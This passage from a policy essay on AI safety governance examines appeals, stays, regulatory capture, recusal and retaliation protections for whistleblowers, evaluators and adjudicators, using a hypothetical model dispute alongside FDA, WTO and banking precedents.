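| Appeals by both sides | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Appeals by developers only | 1 | 11 | 12 |

Developer-only appeals reduce the number of errors from 15 to 12 but add a wrongful clearance, because the reviewer mistakenly reverses one correct block. If a wrongful block costs $200 million and a wrongful clearance costs $10 billion, as assumed earlier for Larkfield 3, the remaining errors cost $101 billion without appeals, $110 billion with developer-only appeals, and about $30 billion with appeals by both sides. On these figures, a law that let only developers appeal would be worse than one with no appeals.

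One-sided appeals would probably distort the first rulings as well. In *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006), the threat of an appeal improves decisions even when nobody appeals, because adjudicators try to avoid being reversed. An adjudicator who can be reversed only for blocking a model can avoid reversal by clearing it. Appeals could also make adjudicators lazier if they assume the reviewer will catch their mistakes.

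### Who could challenge a clearance?

Generally, only the company behind a drug can appeal the FDA's scientific decisions about it. The agency's guidance to companies, *Formal Dispute Resolution* (2017), explains that outsiders are "highly unlikely" to have the necessary information or to understand how a decision affects the drug's development. That is often true, but partly because companies and the agency keep the information confidential. Osier has run its own trial of Larkfield 3, so the FDA's reason wouldn't apply to it.

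Evaluators who have tested a model are good candidates for the right to appeal. They know the evidence, and limiting the right to them would keep out people who simply dislike AI. But an evaluator's need for future access or donations could influence whether it appeals.

Employees like Dahl know even more and have more to lose. Few would put their names to an appeal against their own employer, so an employee should be able to give evidence confidentially to someone else who can file one. An agency's own scientists should also be able to appeal when a superior overrules them to allow a release. Ellis Unger appealed over eteplirsen, but the board that heard him could review only the process.

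State attorneys general have lawyers and investigators, and don't need a developer's goodwill. But most are elected, and a governor who wants a new data centre may pressure them.

Federal courts are another obstacle, because they hear only people who can show that a decision has injured them or soon will. In 2024, the Supreme Court unanimously threw out a challenge to the FDA's relaxed rules for the abortion drug mifepristone. The doctors who brought it opposed abortion and did not prescribe the drug, and they could not show that the rules had harmed them. Osier would probably fail for the same reason, as would a city resident whose risk of dying in an attack had risen slightly. Larkfield could show an injury, since a block costs it money. Congress could let Osier appeal within an agency, where this rule doesn't apply, but the rule would apply to any further appeal to a federal court.

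A public advocate could fill much of the gap. Many US states already have an office that argues for consumers when a utility wants to raise its prices. An advocate for AI safety would need a protected budget, staff with security clearances and the right to see everything the first adjudicator saw. The advocate could take part even when the evidence is secret. Since 2015, the US court that approves secret surveillance has been able to appoint outsiders from a panel of people with security clearances to argue for privacy and civil liberties.

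The advocate should have to say within a few days whether it will appeal a clearance, and publish its reasons if it won't. If it declines, an evaluator that tested the model could ask the reviewer for permission to appeal. This would stop one timid or captured official from blocking an appeal alone.

### Should the reviewer start again?

A reviewer can decide a case afresh, or can defer to the first adjudicator and reverse only a ruling that no reasonable person could have reached on the evidence. Many standards of review fall between these two.

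A reviewer who defers to the first ruling reverses fewer wrong rulings and fewer right ones. Suppose such a reviewer corrects 40% of wrong rulings and spoils 2% of right ones. If losers appeal the 15 wrong rulings and 20 right ones, 9.4 errors remain, compared with five after a fresh decision. But if they appeal all 100 rulings, 10.7 errors remain, compared with 11.5 after a fresh decision. Deference therefore makes more sense when losers appeal regardless of merit, as rich developers might. It also makes more sense when the first adjudicator knows the subject better than the reviewer does.

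US courts reviewing an agency's decision apply different standards to questions of law and questions of fact. For 40 years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, they accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they can consider the agency's view. Congress can still give an agency discretion over a particular question.

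*Loper Bright* did not change how courts review an agency's factual findings. A judge still asks whether the agency had enough evidence and explained its reasoning, not whether another conclusion would have been better. The Supreme Court said in 1983 that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. In 2025, in a case about the environmental review of a Utah railway, it again told lower courts to defer to an agency's reasonable judgements.

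Deference has limits, as a dispute over the sleep drug Hetlioz shows. The FDA refused in 2019 to approve it for jet lag, and the drug's maker, Vanda, eventually went to court. Fierce Pharma's *Vanda and the FDA make nice, agreeing to squash several disputes* reports that a federal appeals court threw out the refusal in August 2025 because the agency's treatment of the trial evidence was "cursory". The court didn't rule that the drug worked. The FDA agreed to look again by 7 January 2026, more than six years after it first refused. The law firm Hogan Lovells thinks the ruling could encourage the agency to resolve such problems earlier.

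If a federal law made Larkfield's framework binding, a judge could decide afresh whether it allows a trial with a half-refusing model, because that is a question of interpretation. But a judge has no good way to answer the scientific question of how much a two-hour trial understates what a novice could do in two weeks. A second laboratory or a panel of specialists should hear that part of the appeal, and a court should check only that they considered the evidence and gave reasons. Courts would also have a role under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress.

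Whether help is "substantial" is both a legal and a scientific question. If a statute banned models that give "substantial help" to a weapon-maker without defining the phrase, developers could ask judges to define it in case after case. A legislature that wants a scientific body to set a numerical threshold should say so in the statute.

### How the FDA hears appeals

The FDA's internal appeal process, called formal dispute resolution, shows roughly how a quick review by specialists works. A company must first ask the officials who rejected its drug to reconsider. It can then appeal to the next level of management and, if it loses, to the level above that. The agency aims to answer within 30 days.

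The company can't submit new evidence on appeal, or a new analysis of old data. It has to take those to the original reviewers, who might have decided differently if they had seen them. This stops a company from saving its best material for a friendlier official. In AI, the same rule would also let a laboratory examine a newly discovered way around a model's refusals before anyone argued about it on appeal.

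Golden (2020), in *Formal Dispute Resolution and the Food and Drug Administration*, reports that the FDA's drug centre accepted 81% of appeals for review between 2003 and 2014. New information was the most common reason for refusing to review an appeal. The centre granted 16% of the 140 appeals it accepted.

That figure may understate what companies gained. Torrente and Kaur (2018), in *Formal Dispute Resolution*, describe nine products that their law firm helped through the process. They think the FDA would count these as three appeals granted and nine denied, because it counts each level of review separately. But seven of the nine products got an easier path to approval. In one case, the FDA denied the appeal but dropped its demand for more trials and sent the existing data to an advisory committee, and it later approved the drug. The firm earns money from appeals and takes on only the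 promising ones, so its clients' results are probably better than average. Still, an appeals system's reversal rate could miss compromises like this one.

In 2026, the FDA's Office of New Drugs reversed the agency's third rejection of the eye drug Lytenava the month after its maker appealed, according to Fierce Pharma's *Outlook moves toward potential US nod for thrice-snubbed eye drug*. The FDA had approved the drug by August (Outlook Therapeutics, 2026).

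Appeals take longer when the company pursues them through more levels. Golden gives a median of 30 days for appeals that stopped at one level, 211 days for two levels and 256 for three. Larkfield's safeguards will be ready in six months, so a 211-day appeal would outlast the reason for the block. Only one of the 29 appeals that went beyond the first level completely overturned the decision below.

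Companies now use the process less. In its *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025, the FDA counts 35 responses to appeals in 2020, 16 in 2024 and 7 in 2025. Fifteen of the 16 responses in 2024 met the 30-day goal, but the 30 days start again when an official asks for clarification or holds a meeting.

The FDA also has a much more elaborate procedure, the Public Board of Inquiry, in which independent scientists hear a dispute in public. It resembles Kantrowitz's science court, and has been far less useful than the procedure with a deadline. The agency has used it only twice, for the sweetener aspartame and the contraceptive Depo-Provera, and Golden thinks it is unlikely to do so again.

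An AI regulator could copy the deadline, the request for reconsideration and the ban on new evidence, but it shouldn't copy the rule that lets only the company appeal. It should send scientific appeals outside the chain of command, because a manager who has been following a case may already have given the reviewers an opinion on it.

### What happens to the model during an appeal?

A *stay* suspends a ruling while someone appeals it. US courts usually ask whether the person appealing is likely to win, whether they would suffer irreparable harm without a stay, and how a stay would affect everyone else.

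Suppose the adjudicator clears Larkfield 3 and the public advocate appeals. The appeal takes a month, and a stay that keeps the model off the market for that month costs $50 million. Without a stay, if Larkfield lets people download the model at once, a successful appeal will come too late to help. If the clearance was wrong, a stay preserves an 80% chance of correcting a $10 billion mistake. The stay is therefore worth its cost if the chance that the clearance was wrong is above about 0.6% ($50 million divided by $8 billion).

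If the model runs only on Larkfield's servers, the company can withdraw it if it loses the appeal. The stay then prevents one month of danger out of the six before the safeguards are ready. If the danger is spread evenly over those months, the chance of error has to be above about 4% to justify the stay. An adjudicator who applied the earlier 2% threshold would already have blocked the model at that level of risk. So an appeal should usually delay the release of downloadable models but not hosted ones. The exception is a hosted model that could give an attacker everything they need in one conversation, because the attacker would still have that information after the model was withdrawn.

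A block should normally stay in force while the developer appeals, because lifting it would give the developer much of what it wanted before anyone had decided the appeal. In return, the developer should get a fast hearing.

Emergency orders need stricter limits, because an official may issue one before hearing from the developer. A US federal judge who issues a temporary restraining order without hearing from the other side can usually keep it in force for only 14 days, and can normally extend it once for the same period. An AI law could copy these limits. It would also need to stop officials from issuing a fresh order each time the old one expired, so a second order on the same model should require new evidence.

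### The court that lost its judges

The World Trade Organization (WTO) had a two-stage system for disputes between governments. A panel ruled first, and the loser could appeal to the Appellate Body, which had seven members and needed three to hear a case. Every country in the WTO had to agree to each appointment.

The United States has blocked new appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body since 2017. It argues that the body's rulings went beyond what WTO members had negotiated, according to RFD News' *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement*. The adjudicators' terms ran out one by one, and since 11 December 2019 the body has had too few of them to hear an appeal.

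Countries can still file appeals, and a panel's ruling doesn't become binding while an appeal is pending. A government that loses can appeal to an empty court and leave the case there indefinitely. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States appealed a ruling on its tax credits this way in February 2026. At the same meeting, it blocked for the 95th time a proposal from 130 countries to start filling the vacancies. By late September the count had reached 100, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*.

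The American complaint had some basis, since a government that thought the judges had misread the treaty had no easy way to correct them. In *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), the Office of the US Trade Representative said that its fundamental concerns remained unaddressed. But blocking appointments disabled the court for everyone, including countries satisfied with it.

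Some governments have built a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Its participants promise in advance to send appeals against each other to three arbitrators from a standing pool, as Pauwelyn (2023) describes in *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)*. It began with 16 WTO members in 2020, according to the political scientist Pelc. Thirty-four members, counting the European Union as one, signed a joint statement that Global Affairs Canada published in March 2026. They included China, Japan and the United Kingdom. The arrangement can't help a country in a dispute with the United States, which has not joined. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain inactive for years and hope the substitute will eventually cover every WTO member.

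An AI appeals body could fail in the same way if a hostile president or legislature stopped filling its seats. Members should stay on until they are replaced, and another institution, such as a court, should make the appointment if a seat stays empty too long. The law should also specify what happens when nobody can hear an appeal. If the first ruling then becomes final, the loser gains nothing by sabotaging the appeals body, although the winner might gain. Legislators need an ordinary way to correct an interpretation they dislike, such as amending the rule for future models.

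### How many appeals are enough?

A second appeal does much less good than the first. In the original example, one round of appeals reduced 15 errors to five, all of them among the 35 cases the reviewer heard. If another equally good reviewer reheard those 35, it would fix four errors and overturn three correct rulings, leaving four errors. One fewer error might not justify another few months of uncertainty for the parties in the other 34 cases. The gain would be even smaller if the second reviewer tended to make the same mistakes as the first.

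One full appeal on the science and one on the law should be enough. Both could run at the same time, so a developer couldn't use one to delay the other.

New evidence is a separate matter. A developer can already return with a better trial or stronger safeguards after a block. An evaluator should likewise be able to reopen a clearance if it finds a danger nobody had tested for. Neither should be able to reopen a case just by rearguing old evidence. If Osier loses its appeal over Larkfield 3, it should have to accept that the model will stay on sale unless it can show the laboratory new evidence.

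## How do industry and government capture decision-makers?

An appeal won't help Osier if Larkfield, or a politician who wants Larkfield 3 on sale, influences both the first adjudicator and the reviewer. But people who lose a case often say that the adjudicator was captured, and some of them must be wrong. Capture therefore needs a definition that people can test, such as a steady shift of rulings towards one interest, against the adjudicator's mandate.

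An agency's mandate matters because some agencies are supposed to help industry. The US government tests AI models through CAISSI, a small office in the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the office as industry's "primary point of contact" in government, arranging tests and joint research and helping companies develop voluntary standards. Working closely with OpenAI is therefore part of the staff's job and not a sign of capture, but the same mandate would make the office a poor choice to rule against OpenAI.

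A shift in an adjudicator's decisions is harder to show, because an adjudicator that clears 18 of 20 models may simply have been sent 18 safe ones. A regulator could test for capture by giving some of the same files, with the names removed, to a second panel and checking whether the disagreements mostly favour one side. It would still need many cases. Suppose an unbiased adjudicator clears half of all close cases and a captured one clears 70%. Out of ten close cases, the captured adjudicator would clear eight or more only 38% of the time, and the unbiased one would do so about 5% of the time by luck. An adjudicator of AI safety disputes might take several years to decide ten close cases, so a regulator can't wait for the statistics and has to monitor the routes by which capture happens.

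An adjudicator that only lacks money or power can also look captured. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the US centre had about $15 million for 2026, while Britain's AI Security Institute had almost six times as much and more than three times the staff. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both listed vulnerabilities that the British institute had found, but none from the US centre. If an office misses more dangers in the models of companies it favours, that suggests capture, because a shortage of testers should affect every company's models. Capture and underfunding can overlap, since a government that wants lax testing can get it by keeping the budget small.

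Companies can capture decision-makers through the fees they pay them, as happened with auditors in Gujarat. An AI developer can also control what decision-makers see, offer them jobs, or win them over to its way of thinking. A government can also give them orders.

### Orders from the White House

In April 2026, the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The head of NIST, the standards institute that houses the centre, took over as acting director.

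In June, officials told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while agencies carried out the president's order on AI and cybersecurity. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

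Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross to let the centre publish again (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department in a letter to explain the halt and the changes of director. The letter cites a July assessment of a Chinese model, Kimi K3, by the centre and its British counterpart, so the halt wasn't complete.

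On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions on AI were made.

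On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that officials at the US centre for AI safety had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The agency's sources were two former officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. The White House didn't answer the agency's specific questions, but said in a statement that President Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force", had asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership.

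None of this proves capture. Elected leaders are entitled to direct agencies, and some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and attention. Its report didn't allege that anyone had changed a test result, but an informal reporting line would make such a change easier to hide. A minister who phones an agency to ask it to reconsider a finding doesn't leave a document that a court or legislature can demand, as a written instruction would. The halt on publication may matter even more, because outsiders who never see the tests can't check whether decisions follow them.

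Industry can also use political command, since a developer with allies in the White House doesn't need to persuade the scientists. In 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. According to Transformer, the decision came out of a struggle among people with influence over the president, including several business leaders, and the centre's tests seem to have had little effect on it.

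### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

More often, developers exert influence by deciding what outsiders can see. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to change this by giving outside evaluators permanent access to the company, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). The evaluators would see roughly what an employee sees, check whether Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks.

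The first team came from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Working on site should help, since an evaluator based at Larkfield might have heard about the two-hour trial from Dahl over lunch.

The comparison with banks is only partly right, because government examiners at the largest American banks can work on site for years but have very different powers.

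| | Examiners at a large US bank | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays them | A government agency, often from compulsory charges on banks | METR, which has said it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluations |
| Who can send them away | Only the agency | Anthropic |
| What they can see | Any record, by law | What Anthropic agrees to show them |
| What they can order | Nothing alone, but their agency can order changes, impose fines and remove executives | Nothing |
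| What they can publish | Very little, because findings are confidential | Their conclusions, after Anthropic's redactions |

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the industry, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The last point is the strongest, because Anthropic would only be breaking a promise if it threw out METR, whereas a bank that threw out its examiners would be breaking the law.

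The complaint about closeness rests partly on METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. The legal scholar James Kwak calls the danger "cultural capture". Regulators tend to adopt the views of people they identify with, admire or often meet, even when nobody offers them anything.

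METR's record so far counts against this. In November, it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's July models might have crossed a threshold. But a shared outlook may matter most in the questions an evaluator never thinks to ask, which don't appear in any report. Someone who spends every day with AI researchers may argue hard about whether progress has doubled but never ask whether the company should be building the next model.

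The consulting firm Accenture will also embed evaluators at Anthropic, and its independence is easier to question. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building such capacity. Accenture helps businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it announced plans to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. It could easily survive without Anthropic's goodwill, but a finding that Claude was dangerous would hurt Accenture's sales. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Anthropic also admits that there is no settled way to fund this work, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

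A voluntary scheme could still become binding. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that banking supervision also began as an agreement among banks before statutes made it mandatory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now wants embedded evaluators written into American law.

Legal powers don't guarantee that anyone will use them, though. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. Michael Barr, who led the Federal Reserve's review, partly blamed a policy change under his predecessor, Randal Quarles, which he said had made supervisors less assertive. Quarles disputed this, and Barr had an obvious interest in blaming him. But the supervisors had enough access to see what was wrong. Their warnings were also confidential, so depositors knew nothing about them, whereas METR can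 at least tell the public that it disagrees.

### Do examiners go easy on future employers?

The evidence from banking is more complicated than the common picture of capture, in which an official treats a company leniently and then takes a job there.

In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used published CVs to trace the careers of American bank regulators. They found that moves both into and out of regulation increased when enforcement was strict. If regulators earned jobs by being lenient, more of them should have left for the private sector when enforcement was soft. The more likely explanation is that banks wanted to hire people who understood demanding rules. That might tempt regulators to make the rules complicated, which is a separate problem from leniency.

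The same three economists, with Sumit Agarwal, then compared how state and federal examiners rate the same bank. They could do this because many American banks with state charters alternate between the two on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) found that federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. More banks failed where state examiners were especially lenient.

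The economists found no sign that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs, although the pattern looks like capture by local banks. State examiners gave more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources. The weight they gave the local economy may reflect an honest disagreement about what supervision is for or a shared outlook, and the study couldn't fully separate the two. The rotation was useful either way, because without it nobody would have had a second rating to compare with the first.

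Patent examiners better fit the popular suspicion that officials favour their future employers. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that examiners at the US patent office approved more applications from law firms that later hired them. They could match each examiner's decisions to a future employer, whereas the banking studies relied more on averages, which could hide favours by a few people.

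AI safety is probably closer to the patent office, because a handful of developers employ many of the specialists and can pay several times what a regulator can. Senior American bank examiners must wait a year after leaving before they can take paid work from a bank they recently oversaw. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for AI auditors both before they join and after they leave. The wait before joining stops people from judging work they have just done, and the wait after leaving makes a job a less certain reward for leniency. Larkfield could get round a one-year wait by holding a job open, but a five-year wait might put off everyone worth hiring as an auditor.

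### How many experts would be left?

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, would rely on a small group of trusted experts. Under their proposal, researchers who publish at NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, would have to let others check the evidence for any claim that a frontier model is safe enough. A confidential panel would examine evidence that was too dangerous to publish. If even the panel couldn't see the evidence, the researchers would have to weaken their claim and couldn't use that evidence to say that a model was below a danger threshold.

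The panel would see some of the industry's most valuable secrets, so it would need strict rules. Members should serve fixed terms, the hosts should log who opens which file, and *recusal* rules should keep people out of cases in which they have an interest. However, recusal could leave very few people to decide a case.

Suppose 200 people in the world could properly judge Larkfield's biology trial. These figures are guesses, but they show how quickly the number falls:

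| Rule | People left |
|---|---|
| Everyone qualified | 200 |
| Nobody who works for a developer (40% do) | 120 |
| Nobody who left one in the past two years (a quarter of the rest) | 90 |
| Nobody with shares in, or funding from, a developer (a third) | 60 |
| Nobody who has worked with Osier or taken a public position on the case (a fifth) | 48 |
| Only people who can get a security clearance (half) | 24 |
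| Only people with time to serve (a third) | 8 |

Eight people could fill one panel of five, with three in reserve. If members could serve only one three-year term, those three would be too few to fill the second panel.

Applying the rules case by case would keep many of these people eligible. In the table, recent jobs, shares and funding exclude 60 people from every case. If their ties were spread evenly over five developers and each person were barred only from cases about the developer they had ties to, 48 of the 60 could still judge Larkfield, and the final number would rise from eight to about 14. They would have to sell any shares in Larkfield's rivals, who would gain from a block. Such a rule would also have let Collin Burns keep his job. Someone might reasonably have worried about a former Anthropic researcher running tests on Anthropic, but he could have stepped aside from those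 tests.

Experts with conflicts of interest can still advise a panel without voting. A virologist funded by Larkfield could declare the funding and answer the panel's questions. The voters could come from neighbouring fields, as Kantrowitz proposed for his science court. For AI, these might include public health and aviation safety, where few people hope for a job at an AI company.

A neutral party needs to keep the logs, which would help investigators trace a leak and show whether panel members had read the evidence before voting. If Larkfield kept them, it could see which files worried an evaluator and prepare its answer, or quietly change related records. Evaluators who work on a developer's computers face the same risk.

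### Safeguards that work against each other

Each route needs a different safeguard, and each safeguard has a price.

| Route | Safeguard | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Control of information | A legal right to any record, and a separate laboratory | It costs more, and more people learn dangerous secrets |
| Jobs | Cooling-off periods, recusal and better pay | Fewer qualified people can serve |
| Shared outlook | Rotation, and members from outside AI | Newcomers know less about the company |
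| Political command | Fixed terms, a protected budget and published instructions | Voters have less control |

Protecting an agency from political pressure can expose it to industry pressure, because an agency that doesn't get its money from a legislature usually gets it from the companies it oversees. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated American savings banks, was funded by their fees, so politicians couldn't punish it by cutting its budget. But banks could choose their regulator by changing their charter, and the office wanted their business. Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, switched to it in 2007. Washington Mutual paid between 12% and 15% of the office's revenue, and the office's director called the bank his largest constituent.

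Senate investigators later found that the office's examiners had recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual between 2004 and 2008, while their superiors did little to make the bank fix them. The bank collapsed in 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress voted to abolish the office in 2010. This case comes much closer to the definition of capture than the state examiners' leniency does, because the office had a mandate to keep banks sound and its leaders repeatedly gave this one the benefit of the doubt despite their staff's repeated reports that it was unsound.

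An AI regulator that relied on developers' cooperation would have a similar weakness, even if it took no money from them. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements. If it became fully independent of the White House but still had no legal right to the models, its staff would face less political pressure but have more reason to please developers. So a law that protects an AI regulator from politicians should also give it the power to demand models and records. Developers could fund the regulator through a compulsory levy at a rate fixed in the statute, without being able to choose a different regulator.

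Fixed terms are useful only if nobody can dismiss members early, and in recent years the US Supreme Court has widened the president's power to remove agency heads. American legislators may therefore achieve more by requiring political instructions to be written down and published within a few days, with any dangerous details removed. The public could then see when a president interferes, although the rule wouldn't prevent it.

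A minister could still change Larkfield's ratio for future models from 2 to 1.5 or to 3, and answer to voters for the choice, but should have no say in what the laboratory reports about Larkfield 3.

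## How can people who report, test or rule be protected from retaliation?

Larkfield could fire Ines Dahl for criticising its trial, or refuse to let Osier test its next model. An official who blocked Larkfield 3 could lose their job or budget, and a government that wanted the model without its safeguards could punish Larkfield for refusing. In each case, whoever retaliates can usually give another reason, so good protection has to work even when nobody can prove the motive.

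### Employees

Companies that punish an employee for reporting a problem usually fire them, push them out or give them worse work. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) examined frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that employees exposed about 17% of them. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said the company had fired them, made them quit or significantly changed their duties.

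The figure relies on the employees' own accounts and covers only frauds that became public, so it leaves out people whose managers quietly fixed the problem. But the employees it does cover were right about the fraud, and that didn't protect them.

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which gives them another way to discourage criticism. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and its documents let it cancel the shares of those who refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over safety concerns, refused to sign and expected to lose about $1.7 million. OpenAI dropped the terms after the news site Vox revealed them. It said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, but the threat alone may have been enough to keep people quiet.

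Motives are harder to establish when someone loses a job. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He said a major reason was a memo he had sent to board members about weak security. OpenAI said his concerns did not lead to his departure. He acknowledged sharing a planning document with outside researchers, which he thought was harmless.

California's SB 53 protects employees of AI developers from retaliation when they report to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An employee who sues must show that the protected report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have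 done the same thing without the report. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

The law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out many people who might notice a problem. Dahl would qualify, but a sales engineer who came across her results might not, and neither would a contractor who recruited the volunteers. The law doesn't protect Dahl if she goes to Osier or a newspaper. It also counts a risk as "catastrophic" only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or breach of regulations, but a developer can run a poor safety test without committing either.

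The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill some of these gaps. It would cover contractors, protect reports of serious dangers even when no law has been broken, and stop companies from making staff sign away their rights. Senators from both parties introduced it in May 2025. It is still a bill, and it will expire if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. In the European Union, the general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors as well as employees.

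A legislature could also pay people to report. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, where a whistleblower can claim a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Such an incentive would be hard to create under SB 53 because the maximum fine is $1 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of large penalties, and even 30% of that fine would be $300,000, much less than Kokotajlo expected to lose.

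### Outside evaluators and critics

A developer can punish an evaluator by not inviting it back, without giving a reason. It can also close a researcher's account. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising and misinformation on the site. Facebook said the researchers' tool collected users' data without permission and that a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required the company to act. A senior official at the commission replied that the settlement didn't stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research.

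Longpre and colleagues (2024) proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing what they find. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Researchers need both, because a company can end a study by suspending the researcher's account even if it never sues.

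Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to adopt safe harbours for auditors too, but only for those who follow established best practices. They also want to avoid a "liability gap", in which nobody pays for harm that careless testing causes. Osier could register its test plan with a neutral body. If Larkfield then closed Osier's account, that body would decide whether the test was in good faith. Osier would lose its protection if it published instructions for a weapon. Even with a safe harbour, Larkfield wouldn't have to show Osier an unreleased model unless Osier had a legal right of access.

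Critics who don't test models can also face legal costs. In 2025, OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit from Elon Musk, one of its founders, over its plan to restructure. OpenAI's lawyers sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents, to at least seven nonprofit groups that had criticised the company. A sheriff's deputy delivered one to Nathan Calvin of Encode at his home. Calvin said OpenAI demanded his private messages about SB 53, including those with legislators and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI wanted to know about everyone his group had spoken to about the restructuring, and that insurers then refused to cover the group.

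Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether they were working with Musk. Encode and the Midas Project denied taking money from him. OpenAI had a fair reason to ask Encode about Musk, but a much weaker reason to ask about SB 53, which had little to do with the lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the subpoenas and wrote that he was possibly risking his career by doing so.

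Federal court rules already require lawyers who subpoena people outside a lawsuit to avoid putting an undue burden on them, and a judge can make the lawyers pay if they don't. But a group with a handful of staff needs its own lawyer to use that rule. An AI law could require a developer to get a judge's approval before it subpoenas any evaluator or critic involved in a safety dispute with it.

### Adjudicators

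An adjudicator's opponents can try to remove them, cut their budget or sue them. In June 2025, President Trump removed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear safety. Hanson, who had four years left in his term, said the president had given no cause. A government can also pressure technical staff without dismissing anyone by changing whom they report to, as the US government did with its office that tests AI models.

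*The Messenger under Attack* (Deyo et al., 1997) describes how a small health research agency faced the other two threats in the 1990s. The agency had published guidelines that found little evidence for surgery in most cases of acute back pain. A company that made screws for spinal operations sued to stop the guidelines and lost. Back surgeons lobbied Congress, which cut the agency's budget by about a fifth, and the agency stopped writing guidelines. The lobbying may not fully explain the cut, because many members of Congress were looking for agencies to shrink that year anyway.

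American federal judges have the strongest protection against retaliation. They serve for life, and Congress can't reduce their pay. Someone who rules on AI safety disputes could get much of the same security from a single fixed term, with removal only for misconduct. However, the Supreme Court may not let Congress protect the head of a federal agency this way.

Judges also have *immunity*, so a person who loses a case can appeal but can't sue the judge for damages. American courts generally give arbitrators the same protection. An AI law should extend it to panel members and to any evaluator that a regulator assigns, because Larkfield could otherwise bankrupt a virologist by suing over a vote. Immunity shouldn't cover certifiers that developers choose and pay. If TÜV Rheinland had been immune, the women with PIP implants couldn't have won damages from it, even for careless inspections.

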